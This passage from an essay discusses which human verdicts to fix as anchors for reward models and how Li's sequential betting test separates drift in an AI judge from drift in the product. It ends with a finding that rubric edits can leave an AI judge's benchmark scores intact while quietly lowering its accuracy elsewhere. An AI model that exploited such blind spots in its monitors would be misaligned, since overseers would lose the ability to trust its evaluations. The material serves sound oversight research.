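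Protecting only the verdicts that raters share filters out individual mistakes. This makes sense when everyone is trying to answer the same question, but it works badly for a word like "respectful". In Blair and colleagues' farm study, agreement between participants was only 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and just one pair of participants relied on the same set of features. Protecting only shared verdicts there would discard most of what distinguished each participant's view.

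Experts' verdicts are worth keeping fixed on matters within their expertise. Szymanski and colleagues found that experts wrote criteria about factual accuracy and preventing misconceptions, often as soon as they had read the prompt, while lay people paid more attention to whether an answer was easy to use. A dietitian's verdict that a meal plan is unsafe for a diabetic is therefore a good one to keep fixed, but she is no better than anyone else at judging whether the plan is pleasant to read. Expertise in moral questions gives even less assurance, as the order effects among professional philosophers suggest.

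Confidence is the easiest thing to ask about, but probably the weakest guide to which verdicts should stay fixed. It may help predict whether a verdict will last, since people in the small study of repeated chatbot comparisons were somewhat more likely to stand by their strong preferences than by weak ones. But as the critics of Rawls's filter pointed out, confidence is not evidence that a verdict is right.

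Which verdicts should stay fixed depends on the question. An expert's verdict with a checkable reason should outweigh any number of confident lay verdicts on whether an answer is medically safe. Only a user's own repeated choices can settle how much warmth she wants. Where people disagree about values, a developer can use these rules to find out who holds which view firmly, but choosing one view as the anchor still means taking a side in the disagreement.

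### Easy anchors and shared mistakes

Most verdicts that pass these tests will be easy ones, like the kidney choices that hardly anyone disputed. A reward model probably gets these right already, so keeping them fixed teaches it very little.

Under the Bradley-Terry loss, an easy anchor whose verdict the model gives a probability of 0.99 produces a gradient on the reward gap of magnitude only 0.01. A verdict on a close pair, at 0.6, produces a gradient of 0.4, which is forty times as large. Once the model has learned the easy anchors, they are mostly useful for detecting serious failures. If a later version gets one wrong, it has a serious problem, but getting them all right is little evidence that it judges the hard cases well.

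Developers could include some hard cases among the anchors, if people reached a settled view on them after thinking through the reasons on both sides. Collecting these judgments takes far more work than collecting quick comparisons, and whoever leads the discussion can influence the view people settle on.

More worryingly, the anchors may be wrong. Suppose every rater skims past the line about the fall and prefers the reassuring answer. They agree with each other, feel sure, and would say the same next week, so the verdict passes three of the four tests. An expert who read as quickly would miss the line as well. If this verdict becomes an anchor and some raters do notice a fall in a similar message, their verdicts will conflict with the protected one. The loop then sends the correct verdicts back for review, much as protecting *Switch* made the agent in the trolley example give up her other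 judgments.

Anchors, like Rawls's provisional fixed points, don't have to be permanent. Good reasons to reopen one would include evidence that the rater missed a fact in the case, relied on a false claim, or understood the question differently from everyone else. If two anchors give opposite answers to cases with no relevant difference between them, that would also be a reason to reopen both. The reward model's disagreement with an anchor would only justify checking for these problems.

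This answers the objection only if somebody finds the reason, and the raters who missed the fall will probably miss it again. Developers need information from outside the group, which could come from a new reader, a specialist, or a record of what happened to the patient. DNA tests provided such information in the case of Britain's rule against trying a person twice. The anchor will stay fixed if nobody outside the group sees the error and no later event reveals it.

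Reopening anchors can also become too easy. A developer who reviews only the anchors that a new model fails, and keeps looking until they find a reason to change them, will end up with anchors that the model passes. Developers can make this harder by writing down the acceptable reasons in advance, reviewing some of the anchors that the model already passes, and leaving the decision to someone who gains nothing from a better score.

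### Did the system change, or the judge?

Anchors can also help explain why a score has changed. Many companies use an AI judge to monitor a product built on a language model. If the average score drops, the product may have got worse, or the judge's developer may have updated the judge without announcing it.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these explanations with a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. The current judge scores one of these items at regular intervals, alongside the product's new outputs. Changes to the product can't affect the fixed items, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels shifts, the judge must have changed.

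The difficulty is to tell a real shift from noise while checking continuously. Ordinary significance tests fail at this, because each new check is another chance of a false alarm. When Li repeated a standard test after every new observation, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has become harsher:

$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_i\,(q_0 - g_i)\big)$$

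Here $g_i$ is the judge's score minus the human label on the $i$-th check, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $q_0$ is the average gap before monitoring began. The stake $\lambda_i$ depends only on earlier checks. If the judge hasn't changed, $g_i$ equals $q_0$ on average, so each bet is fair and the winnings $W_n$ don't tend to grow. If the judge has become harsher, $g_i$ tends to fall below $q_0$ and the winnings build up. A gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Li runs ten such series at once, one for each direction of change (harsher or more lenient) on each of five scoring criteria, so raising an alarm at 100 keeps the total risk of a false alarm to at most 10%.

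A second monitor tracks the product's scores to detect a fall. Li's rule attributes the problem to the judge if the judge's alarm goes off first, or within a set number of items after the product's alarm. Otherwise, it attributes the problem to the product. When both have changed, the rule still selects the judge, because the product's scores can't be trusted until someone has checked the judge.

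Li tested this on two real changes to a Gemini judge. One switched to a different model version, which scored more leniently. With 200 labelled items and a check after every fifth output, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With only 50 labelled items and a check after every twentieth output, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. It never attributed the change to the product, but that was partly guaranteed, because a more lenient judge doesn't make the product's scores fall.

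The other change gave the judge stricter instructions, which did lower the product's scores. When the rule waited up to 300 items for the judge's alarm, it correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in all 120 on the second. When it waited only 50 items, it wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 29 runs on the first dataset and 5 on the second.

Repeated controls can also be used with human raters, as in the two-wave study that hid an unchanged research idea among new ones. But raters may recognise a repeated item and give their old answer from memory. They would also get bored if they had to score a control after every fifth answer for months.

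A deeper problem is that using the product can change how people judge. Li's reasoning relies on the fact that a worse product doesn't change an AI judge's scores on old items. But if using a medical assistant makes people want more reassurance, they will judge the old items differently too, and the controls alone can't show that the assistant was the cause.

Controls also can't show which standard is better, and the new verdicts may deserve more trust than the old labels. Li makes a related point about outdated labels and recommends relabelling the fixed items from time to time. Relabelling an anchor verdict would mean reopening it, which would again require a stated reason.

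Fixed verdicts also guard against errors only in the subjects they cover. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that edits to an AI judge's written instructions could leave its benchmark results intact while lowering its accuracy in another domain, by up to 9.5% for helpfulness and 27.9% for harmlessness. A developer who rewrites the instructions after a dispute about headaches should therefore check the judge against some fixed verdicts about grief, tax and software too.
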